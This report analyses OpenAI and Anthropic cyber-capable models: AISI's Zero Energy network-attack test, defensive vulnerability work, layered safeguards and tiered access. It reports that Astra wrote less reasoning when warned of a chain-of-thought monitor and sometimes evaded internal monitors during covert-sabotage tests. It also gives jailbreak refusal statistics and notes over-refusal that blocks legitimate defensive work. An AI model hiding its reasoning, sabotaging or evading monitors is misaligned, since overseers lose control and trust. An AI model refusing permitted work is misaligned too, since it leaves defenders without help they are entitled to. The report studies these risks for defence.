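AISI's earlier simulated networks were limited as tests of the Critical threshold. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that their designers arranged vulnerabilities into a chain for the model to follow, and that the networks lacked defensive tools and active defenders. Sol had usually completed one of these simulations, The Last Ones, but the network it represented was small and weakly defended.

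Zero Energy, which AISI reported on in December 2026, was much harder. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and did not deliberately include a route to the goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route.

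The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. Each model started with a computer on the network but no login. Its goal was to recover a stored form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI gave the models only this goal.

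| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

An infrastructure problem ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had not expected any public model to complete Zero Energy in 2026. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that "we expected this range to remain a challenge for much longer", as quoted in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

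Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. This behaviour is much better evidence for the Critical condition about novel attacks than anything OpenAI published when it rated Astra, because the models had only a goal, the network had strong defences, and nobody had prepared a route. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* also reports that the models' behaviour supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both.

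### How far the result can be trusted

A misconfigured router weakens this result considerably, because it let the models reach internal systems that they should have reached only after breaking into other machines. AISI described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise", according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The models still had no login, but they skipped part of the attack. Zero Energy therefore doesn't show that Astra can break into a hardened network from outside and complete an attack. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately.

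The absence of human defenders matters nearly as much. Automated protection was running, but no security team monitored or responded to alerts. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted almost two days, which would give a competent team plenty of time to notice it. AISI had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not be able to repeat the attack.

The network was also easier to attack because AISI had disabled a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, which worked badly in the simulation, and because the systems lacked recent security updates. Other conditions may have made the attack harder, since the models had no internet access and could find no careless employees to deceive or forgotten old systems to exploit. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports the NCSC's view that the simulated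 network may be more secure than many real ones. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the newest models could possibly, and perhaps likely, compromise some British company networks on their own, but he warned against treating the test as proof that they could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

### What Sol's failure adds

These caveats weaken the evidence about Sol less. If Sol ran on the same misconfigured network, as seems likely, it had the same advantage and still failed. It also faced no human defenders and had no safeguards restricting it. A model that cannot reach the goal under those conditions is unlikely to reach it on a real network with the same defences and a security team.

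AISI regards its results as a lower bound, however, so Sol's score of zero offers only limited reassurance. Sol might have done better with better software around it, a larger budget or a person steering it. A person's help wouldn't count towards Critical, but the other two improvements would. AISI's result is most useful as a comparison. On the same test, Astra succeeded every time and Sol never did, so the line OpenAI drew between them corresponds to a real difference in ability.

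Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks down the September FrontierCyber scores by difficulty, which helps explain why Sol did better than in July. Sol's score rose from 11% to 14% on easy challenges, from 13% to 15% on medium ones, and from 6% to 17% on hard ones. Adding easier challenges to the set would not normally produce the largest gain on hard ones. Unless Irregular changed which challenges it counts as hard, the July tests may have underestimated Sol on the hard challenges, which matter most.

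Sol was therefore probably closer to the threshold than its first results suggested, though Astra still performed much better, solving 39% of the hard challenges in the same set.

Zero Energy also doesn't answer the question raised by Hugging Face, because each run tested a single model, whereas the July attack depended on several hundred agents that shared their findings. Sol's failure on Zero Energy could reflect a limit of the model or of one run working alone. Repeating the test with a large group of Sol agents that share their findings, and with no stronger model among them, would show which explanation is right.

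## What can a model below Critical do for defenders?

A model below Critical can do much of the work of finding and repairing flaws if people direct it and check its results. In 2026, Poland's computer emergency response team used two such models to find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik routers, and the manufacturer fixed all six. Models below Critical are less useful when a defender needs a finished exploit against a hardened target, or wants assurance that a stronger model would find nothing.

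### Defensive tasks and the Critical definition

The table compares eight common defensive tasks with the two Critical conditions, on unaided zero-day exploits and novel attacks.

| Task | Ability it needs | Does Critical include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing source code | Reading a large program and noticing where it trusts something it shouldn't | In part, because a model must find an unknown flaw before it can exploit it |
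| Sorting reports | Telling real flaws from false alarms and judging how serious they are | No, though a model hunting for exploits needs similar judgement |
| Confirming that a flaw is real | Reproducing the fault and showing what an attacker could gain | Only if the proof is a working exploit |
| Writing and testing patches | Understanding the cause, changing the code and checking that the program still works | No |
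| Analysing malware | Working out what a hostile program does, usually without its source code | No |
| Building detections | Describing the traces of an attack so that monitoring software can recognise them | No |
| Responding to intrusions | Reconstructing events from records and deciding what to shut off | No |
| Authorised penetration testing | Finding a way through a client's defences and using it | Only if the model plans and carries out a novel attack on a hardened target by itself |

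Models could audit code long before they approached the Critical threshold. The Frontier Model Forum reports that a language-model agent found and patched a flaw in the open-source database SQLite by itself in the summer of 2024, during a challenge set by DARPA, the American defence research agency. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that Aardvark, its tool for scanning code and proposing patches, had found new flaws in open-source software. OpenAI had not yet treated any model as High, the level below Critical, so a model can help find flaws and draft fixes before it reaches even that level.

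Sorting reports takes a skill that also matters for reaching Critical, even though it looks like the most harmless task in the table. OpenAI said Sol fell short of Critical partly because it was poor at telling promising crashes from useless ones, and sorting incoming reports takes much the same judgement. If OpenAI trained a model to excel at sorting, the model might also gain some of the ability Sol lacked as an attacker.

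A model below Critical can help with penetration testing for the many companies that want to know whether familiar methods would work on their network. A client with strong defences would learn less from Sol, which never managed to take over AISI's hardened network.

### When the proof is an exploit

Confirming a flaw is the hard case for a model below Critical, because a defender sometimes can't show that a flaw matters without building a working exploit, as an attacker would. An overworked company may put a report aside if it thinks an attacker could only crash the program, and a working exploit proves that the attacker could do more.

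OpenAI published an example of how two models responded to a request about a known flaw in a popular web framework. One explained how to identify affected versions and offered to draft a plan for checking an organisation's own systems without an exploit. The other, GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model for vetted defenders, wrote an exploit and used it to take over a test service. The version check would be enough for a team that only needs to know which machines to update. The exploit is more useful to a team that has to prove a particular machine is exposed, perhaps because its owner insists that some other defence protects it.

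A model below Critical can provide that proof, because it can write an exploit for one particular product with a person steering it. In December 2025, OpenAI explained that High includes models that can "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems". Sol later wrote several complete exploits for current products in Irregular's tests and kept its High rating.

The conflict is more serious for people who defend browsers, phones and operating systems. They may want to know whether an attacker could use a flaw to get through all of a product's layers of protection, and a model that could reliably answer that for many such products without human help would meet the first Critical condition. But defenders can often act without knowing this. Google fixed a high-severity flaw that GPT-5.6-Cyber found in Chrome, even though the exploit OpenAI described would not have gotten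 an attacker out of the browser's outer sandbox.

Some serious flaws need hardly any exploit. According to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, used an OpenAI model to find a flaw with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The program didn't check whether someone had already used an account recovery link. A tester could confirm this by using the same link twice on a test account.

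### Advantages that defenders have

A company that sells closed software can give a model the source code, while an attacker usually has only the finished program. Hans de Vries of ENISA argued in May 2026 that companies no longer have an excuse for not knowing about flaws in their own applications (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software*). Outside researchers often lack this advantage because they don't have the source code, and defenders of open-source software lack it because attackers can read the code too.

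Because defenders have permission, they can also build copies of a system, crash them thousands of times and restore them without worrying that anyone will notice. Sol is unreliable at avoiding detection, which would be a serious weakness in an attacker but doesn't matter to someone testing their own product.

Defenders can also have people review the model's work. An attacker could do this too, but a criminal who wants to attack thousands of companies cheaply has more to gain from a model that works unaided. A software company with a security team already employs people who can discard bad leads. The Critical definition excludes human help, so we can learn little from Sol's unaided failures about what Sol can do with such a team.

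Defenders also benefit from fixing known flaws. Zorz (2026) reports in *EU cyber scores look healthy* that ENISA found 45% of surveyed IT service providers took over three months to patch critical systems. A model could help these providers find affected machines, test an update and plan its installation. This help wouldn't require discovering a zero-day, and it would probably do more for many of them than a list of new flaws.

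Defenders also have disadvantages. An attacker may need only one flaw, while defenders have to find as many as possible and then persuade customers to install the fixes. Defenders' mistakes also do them more harm when shared with other people. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the security company JFrog examined 55 entries from one online code repository and found that AI had invented 54. The fake entries had still reached the US government's official database of CVEs, the public, numbered records of known flaws. Security teams rely on that database to decide what to fix, so a model that produces convincing false reports can make defence worse.

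### GPT-5.6-Cyber

In August 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more specialised and less restricted version of Sol. It reaches the High threshold but not Critical. Vetted customers can get it through Daybreak Red, an access tier for work such as vulnerability research and exploit validation.

The change in refusals was dramatic. OpenAI tested the models on requests involving exploit chains, ways around logins and other advanced security work.

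| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen requests to Sol, but the model still refuses nearly everything in this test. Sol may still be useful to defenders, since OpenAI chose the test requests from the most sensitive part of security work and still recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders. The test measures how often a model responds, so the completed requests may include wrong answers.

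The extra training improved some of GPT-5.6-Cyber's skills more than others. It beat Sol at finishing exploits on ExploitGym. It also did better when OpenAI gave both models current open-source programs and asked them to find new flaws, prove their greatest possible impact and judge their severity accurately.

But Sol did better on a test of finding flaws and reporting them, apparently because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also led on ExploitBench when both models had 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600. The Next Web concluded that GPT-5.6-Cyber is better at the narrow offensive task but not uniformly better at the work around it. That seems right. The weaker reports matter because the people who maintain the software have to work from them to fix the flaws.

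One early customer was much more enthusiastic. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps, which helped AISI build Zero Energy, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose to publish this testimonial, so it isn't typical evidence, but it suggests that a model can become much more useful to specialists without reaching Critical.

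OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to look for flaws in real software. The model found two in Chrome's V8 engine, and OpenAI's researchers checked both before reporting them to Google. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google patched one, CVE-2026-15903, in mid-July. The model also found at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, three critical flaws in a popular database, and more than 400 privilege-escalation flaws in an operating system kernel.

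Some coverage overstated the V8 result. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* describes the two flaws as a way out of the browser's sandbox. OpenAI refers instead to the V8 heap sandbox, a smaller compartment inside the browser, and treats escaping the browser's outer sandbox as a later stage. Astra got through the outer sandbox too when OpenAI tested it on a hardened browser. GPT-5.6-Cyber's chain was impressive, but it didn't show that the model could complete an attack on a browser.

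OpenAI reported more than 410 flaws but, as of August 10, had identified only one that a manufacturer had fixed. It was still working with partners and open-source developers to disclose and repair the mobile, database and kernel flaws, which can take months. OpenAI didn't say how many of the model's suspected flaws were false alarms, or how many of the 400 kernel flaws its researchers had confirmed. Until it does, the total is better evidence that the model finds many possible flaws than that it has made software safer.

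### CERT Polska's router flaws

The Polish result is smaller but much easier to interpret. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, used two AI models to find six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system on MikroTik's routers. *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited* (2026) names the models as GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both were below Critical, since OpenAI described Astra as the first model it had placed at that level. CERT Polska doesn't say which model found which flaw, so the six flaws are evidence of what models below Critical can do, but not of what Sol can do alone.

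The researchers chose where to look and built an isolated lab of MikroTik machines. An AI agent then created and restored the machines, compared software versions, analysed compiled code, and wrote scripts to confirm suspected flaws. One especially productive method was modelling a network protocol as a series of steps and checking how the router behaved when a step was missing, repeated or out of order.

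People still did the most labour-intensive work. They gave the models background on RouterOS, designed safe tools, chose directions for the research, threw out false conclusions and worked out what each flaw let an attacker do. Every hypothesis had to hold up on a real RouterOS system, and the team repeated the tests on clean machines. CERT Polska says the models greatly sped up the analysis but didn't replace this work. It doesn't report how many false conclusions the team threw out or how many hours the models saved.

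An attacker who combined two of the flaws could take full control of a router without a password if the router accepted remote logins from the internet. The models had helped find a complete attack chain against an important product. This doesn't put them at Critical, because people guided the research throughout and it covered only one product. But it shows that a skilled team can find such a chain with help from a model that can't do the whole job.

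MikroTik fixed all six flaws, and CERT Polska confirmed that the patches stop the attacks it has seen. But eSecurity Planet's *MikroTik RouterOS Vulnerabilities Actively Exploited via SSH* reports that successful attacks had begun by September 2, a day before MikroTik released the patches. CERT Polska doesn't explain how the attackers learned of the flaws. After the release, other people worked out some of the bugs by comparing the patched software with the old version, so CERT Polska published its warning earlier than planned.

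The benefit then depended on router owners. SecurityWeek reports that a September scan found more than 120,000 MikroTik devices whose remote login service was reachable from the internet. For the first time, MikroTik sent a phone alert to people who had its app. ENISA (2026) had warned that frontier models shorten the whole process from discovering a flaw to exploiting it. Faster discovery helps defenders only if the later steps speed up too. For some of these routers, the alert may have helped as much as a better model would have.

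### The ENISA and CERT-EU review

ENISA's results are promising, but it is harder to tell the capability level of the model it used. The agency found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, including the one with the account recovery link, and OpenAI says fixes exist for all four. Clubic reports that the EU gained access to OpenAI's tool in July, before Astra's release, but describes the model only as an advanced one from OpenAI. It could have been Sol, but these accounts don't confirm it.

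In November, ENISA and CERT-EU, the team that handles security incidents for EU institutions, reported on a larger review of 27 software projects. According to OpenAI, maintainers had assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them. If so, they rejected only about four, a very low rate of false alarms.

The review's results can't be credited to models below Critical, because OpenAI gives one figure for all the models tested, which included its own and apparently others. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* confirms that ENISA was already testing GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5 by September 10. Astra is at Critical, so the 84 confirmed issues may include some that only a model at that level found.

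The 95% also covers only issues that reached a maintainer and got an answer, so it isn't the rate at which a model's unchecked findings prove correct. OpenAI credits the combination of AI and human expertise, and experts may have removed many weak findings before anyone sent a report. For a maintainer, though, the rate after human checking is the one that matters, because incoming reports are worth reading if 95% of them are real.

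### How many findings become fixes

Anthropic's models provide another comparison, although the company's main safety policy has no cyber threshold. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found a flaw in Firefox's JavaScript engine in 20 minutes. Anthropic then used its stronger Mythos model to scan more than a thousand open-source projects. By June 2026, Mythos had produced 23,019 findings, and Anthropic estimated that 6,202 of them were of high or critical severity. Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches.

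That is one patch for roughly every 16 reports. The count was early, and some patches were surely on the way, but people seem to have been struggling to check and repair flaws as fast as Mythos could flag possible ones. Risky Business reports about 1,500 confirmed flaws, a number Anthropic expected to reach as many as 3,900.

Reports of security flaws surged across the industry before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. The research group Epoch AI counted about 1,500 high-severity and critical flaws reported by 21 organisations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. The rise began around the announcement of Mythos Preview in April. OpenAI's claim that Sol matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench suggests that a model with roughly Sol's skill can contribute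 to a surge of this size, though one benchmark is weak evidence that the two are equally good at finding flaws.

| Model and user | Level | Findings | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI | High | More than 410 flaws | One fix identified by August 10 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol, CERT Polska | Below Critical | 6 flaws | All confirmed and fixed |
| Unnamed OpenAI model, ENISA | Unknown | 4 flaws | All fixed |
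| Several models, ENISA and CERT-EU | Possibly mixed | 88 issues assessed | About 84 confirmed |
| Mythos, Anthropic | No cyber threshold in main policy | 23,019 findings | 1,596 reported, 97 patched by June |
| GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI | Critical | 81 serious flaws in Firefox | Reported to Mozilla with proposed patches |

These totals can't be used to rank the models. The users searched different software, spent different amounts of money, and counted flaws at different stages. For example, CERT Polska reported only flaws that had passed its checks, while most of Mythos's findings hadn't yet reached a maintainer.

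Nearly all the evidence also concerns finding flaws. Malware analysis, detection and incident response are the tasks furthest from Critical, so a model below Critical should be able to help most freely with them, but measured results are scarce. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* argues that defenders can make real gains if they use AI systematically, including for detection and response. OpenAI reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month with the company's cybersecurity models. That is heavy use, but the figure doesn't measure how many intrusions NATO caught or how much sooner it caught them.

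### What defenders lose below the line

Defenders who use Sol instead of Astra lose less in finding flaws than in proving what those flaws can do. Sol came close to Astra at finding and triggering flaws in browser engines, but it completed exploits for recent V8 flaws about a third as often as Astra. A browser maker that only needs new leads would give up little by choosing Sol, but one that also needs to know which leads are dangerous would learn much less.

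In Sandbox Bench, Astra defeated ten of the programs modelled on software from OpenAI's own defences, and Sol defeated one. If OpenAI had relied on Sol to check those programs, it might have kept trusting most of them. Sol may have noticed some of the flaws but failed to exploit them, and its score wouldn't count those.

One of the largest gaps between Astra and Sol is in reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. Astra did far better at this on SRE-Bench. The definition of Critical doesn't include reverse engineering, and the threshold wasn't set to keep it from defenders, but malware analysts do it constantly and would be worse off with Sol. A developer might be able to improve this skill separately, as OpenAI improved some specialised skills in GPT-5.6-Cyber without reaching Critical. The separation wouldn't be perfect, because reverse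 engineering also helps people find flaws in closed-source software.

Astra also cost about a third as much as Sol per success in Irregular's tests, so a small security team with a fixed budget could use it to cover more software. However, the tests measured successful attacks, not how many extra repairs would have followed.

A defender who uses a weaker model can be less sure that no flaws remain. Suppose the company that makes the hospitals' letter program searches its code with Sol and fixes everything it finds, until several searches in a row find nothing. The program is safer than before, but the company can't conclude that an attacker with a model like Astra would also find nothing. That uncertainty matters most to the makers of browsers, phones and operating systems, whose products justify an attacker's most expensive efforts. An organisation that takes three months to install a patch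 has a more urgent problem, which a model below Critical can already help with.

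## Can a model at Critical serve defenders safely?

Some defenders already use models at Critical. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers, and the model has found flaws in Firefox and other widely used software. OpenAI leaves the dangerous ability in the model and controls who can use it. Those controls did well in OpenAI's published tests, but they also block legitimate work and limit most individual researchers to models below Critical.

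Keeping every model below Critical would deny this ability to the makers of browsers, phones and operating systems, who have the most to gain from it. Controlling access lets them use it, but safeguards don't lower Astra from Critical, so OpenAI has to keep attackers from using the model's capabilities.

### The layers around GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI planned Astra's safeguards around three kinds of disaster: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack on industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions. It also assumed that attackers might split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests or take over a vetted user's account.

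If someone with an ordinary account asks Astra for an exploit chain against the hospitals' letter program, Astra's training should make it refuse. OpenAI can switch on a stricter setting for accounts it considers higher risk, which makes Astra also refuse most requests that could serve either attack or defence.

If Astra starts to answer anyway, classifiers can interrupt it. A fast classifier passes conversations about hacking to a slower model, which checks the answer against OpenAI's rules and can block it. In some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors Astra's internal activity and pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. For users outside Daybreak, these systems also restrict searching for vulnerabilities at large scale and building exploit chains.

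OpenAI looks for patterns across requests and can respond by monitoring the account more closely, tightening its limits, prompting the user to apply for Daybreak, or banning the account. It calls this a "coarse tool" and admits that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

A separate monitor checks for harm that no user asked for. It reads Astra's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes as it works) and can pause or end a task. The monitor runs alongside the task, so Astra could do damage before the monitor reacts. For some requests from outside software, the monitor can send an alert but cannot stop the task.

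OpenAI says later tests indicate that the safeguards it gave customers in July would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which is encouraging for ordinary use. But OpenAI had turned off many of those safeguards for the test that led to the break-in, so they offered little protection during that test.

Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy and sometimes mentioned that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. With that warning alone, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor caught fewer attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack. In other tests, OpenAI asked Astra to carry out secret sabotage, and Astra sometimes got past the company's internal monitors.

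### What the 91.5% refusal rate establishes

Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI used other AI models to write the prompts to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data.

Chance doesn't explain the difference, since the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol). But the comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage, because the attackers designed the prompts to beat its predecessors and Astra had trained against some of the same attackers. The prompts were also much harder than normal traffic, so Sol's score doesn't mean that it helps with two in five harmful requests in ordinary use.

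Astra's score also does not mean that 8.5% of attacks would succeed. The other layers might stop some of them, and an answer that counts as unsafe may fall well short of a working exploit.

But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and repeated attempts might get the account banned, but the example shows why the other layers matter. OpenAI also tested the model against attackers that adapted to its answers, and gave credit only if it avoided unsafe help in every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too.

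OpenAI also tested the refusals and other safeguards together. Previously reported jailbreaks did not lead to successful exploits on ExploitBench. Automated searches found new jailbreaks that got help with exploit development, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private companies then looked for serious jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria, even though their job was easier than a real attacker's because they could see which layer had blocked each attempt.

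These results suggest that misusing Astra would take skill and persistence. They don't show that it is impossible, and OpenAI expects some broadly reusable jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single harmful answer because an attacker would probably need help many times. A hacker has less need for repeated help, because they can copy and reuse a single finished exploit.

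A high refusal rate can also be a sign that a model refuses too much. GPT-6 Luna scored 87.5% on the same test, but OpenAI warns that some of the model's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too.

The improvement did not fully carry over to OpenAI's next models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. OpenAI adjusted what the new models refuse and tightened their default limits on riskier security requests. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the program in 53.5% of its attempts on recent V8 flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI concedes that the new models are less useful for the security work it permits.

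### How Daybreak admits defenders

OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier is for everyday defensive work, and its Daybreak Red tier is for advanced research. OpenAI decides whom to admit by considering the applicant's identity, the intended work, the risk, and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. A commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval. Users may test only systems they own or have permission to test.

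Vetting confirms who someone is more reliably than it predicts what they will do. An approved employee could turn dishonest, or a criminal could steal the employee's login. OpenAI therefore keeps monitoring approved users and requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they use Blue.

At Astra's launch, OpenAI published figures showing that Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol completed far more security requests with Blue. Both completed all the requests to find, analyse and patch vulnerabilities. Astra's completion rate for proof-of-concept exploits rose from 2.4% to 92%, and Sol's rose from 5% to 90%. For red-teaming, which means imitating an attacker to test defences, Astra's rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9% and Sol's from 8% to 66%. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive security work for Red, and with Blue, Astra completed only 3.5% of the requests in OpenAI's test of that work.

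Most Blue users don't get that version of Astra now, and may never have. OpenAI said on September 1 that a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced cyber abilities first and that access through Blue would follow. Its help page, updated since GPT-6.2 came out in November, gives narrower rules for access.

| Model | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
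| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | None | None | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | None | None | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

A defender whose organisation has only Blue therefore gets fewer refusals from models below Critical but not from those OpenAI has rated Critical, so the threshold largely determines which models the defender can use for sensitive work.

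Individuals can apply for Blue but not Red, although OpenAI says a few may have Red as an exception. The independent researcher who found the flaw in the letter program would probably have to work with a model like Sol. She could still search the code and confirm the flaw, but she couldn't use Astra to find out how far a stronger attacker might get.

### What defenders gained and who was left out

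The clearest gains from a model at Critical come from GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. Besides the Firefox flaws, the model found a critical flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, and worked on 948 possible or confirmed flaws in the Linux kernel.

Press accounts of the Linux work differ. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites CyberScoop's report that the model developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, and TechCrunch's report that it prepared patches for 948 "potential issues". TechCrunch's claim is weaker because potential issues can include false alarms. CyberScoop also reported that the software's owners had patched all the flaws. TechCrunch put the cost at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per issue, which would be cheap if even a modest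 share were serious.

Fixing flaws remains slower than finding them. OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet, a programme that helps open-source projects. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that by October 25 the programme had 1,995 findings in 68 projects and had written 679 patches. The projects had accepted 466 of those patches, and 1,316 findings still had no patch. OpenAI introduced the programme in June, before Astra's release, so these numbers don't measure what a model at Critical adds.

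The patches also need checking. Trail of Bits looked at more than 130 changes that projects had already adopted and found 21 regressions, which break or slow something that used to work. None of them broke a security protection, but a bad patch gives maintainers another problem to fix.

Governments and large institutions have had the easiest access to OpenAI's cyber models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to help protect civilian infrastructure. The announcement doesn't specify which models each uses, so some of this work may rely on models below Critical.

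Small hospitals, schools and water companies often lack the staff to run such a model. OpenAI's action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), proposed to reach them through security vendors and other intermediaries. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that partner companies can now build the models into products and services for their clients. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for essential services and organisations with few resources. Access through a vendor could help a hospital more than direct access would, if the hospital's vendor takes part and somebody installs the fixes.

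Some independent researchers complain, according to TechCrunch, that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with the guardrails removed. Their complaint is strongest for the advanced work that Blue still blocks, and weaker for confirming flaws, because Sol completes most requests for proof-of-concept exploits under Blue.

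Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that it expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and that extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. Long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking could also trigger the checks. A user of ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool may be able to review a paused task and continue it, but a task run through the API, the connection that other software uses, stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits will keep some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses.

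### Anthropic's smaller circle

Anthropic initially relied much more on choosing its users, limiting Claude Mythos Preview to its Project Glasswing partners and a small group of other organisations. With so few users, Anthropic could know each of them fairly well, and most attackers had no account to misuse. But capable defenders outside the group could not use the model directly.

In its April plan, OpenAI criticised this kind of release without naming Anthropic. It argued that attackers "will not wait" and that national security depends on many defenders, including local governments and small suppliers. It proposed several levels of access instead, with stricter vetting and monitoring for more powerful models.

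OpenAI had a commercial interest in that argument, and it has since moved some way towards the approach it criticised. It gave Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group first and released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers. Daybreak as a whole is still much broader than Glasswing, and OpenAI says it includes "thousands" of security professionals. Many of them, however, can't use the strongest models for sensitive work.

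The backlog of unrepaired findings from Mythos also weakens the case for wide access. More users would have helped if they had checked reports and repaired software, but not if they had mainly reported more findings.

### Reducing the ability itself

A developer could also try to make a model worse at attacking while keeping it good at defence. It could leave exploit code out of the training data, remove specific knowledge from a finished model (known as unlearning), or train the model to repair flaws without training it to exploit them. Unlike refusals, these methods could put a model below Critical if they worked. OpenAI's summary of its safeguards for Astra describes refusals, monitoring and enforcement, but no attempt to make the model worse at attacking.

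Astra's test results suggest that filtering the training data would achieve only part of this. It might have kept Astra from falling back on a remembered flaw in ExploitBench, but not from finding the two zero-days it used in the newer version of that test. Astra had to find those by reading code closely and testing its ideas, which a good defender also needs to be able to do.

Reducing only the ability to finish exploits might be easier, since Sol lags behind Astra much more there than in finding flaws. But OpenAI didn't create that gap on purpose, and it came partly from Sol's poor judgement about leads, which also makes a model less useful to defenders.

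Training GPT-6 Cyber to stay within limits changed what the model tends to do but did not remove its cyber capabilities, so OpenAI still rates it Critical.

### How the options compare

| Option | Misuse | Blocked legitimate work | If someone steals the model | Dependence on vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model below Critical | A user who defeats the safeguards gets a weaker attacker | Fewer restrictions, but some work is beyond the model | The thief gets the weaker model | Moderate |
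| Keep a model at Critical and vet users in tiers | Depends on refusals, classifiers and monitoring | Considerable, by OpenAI's own account | The thief gets the full ability | High |
| Give a strong model to a few partners | Fewer users to watch | Nearly everyone outside the group | The thief gets the full ability | Very high, but for few users |
| Remove attacking ability | Low if the removal works | Any work that needs the lost skills | The thief may be able to train the ability back in | Low |

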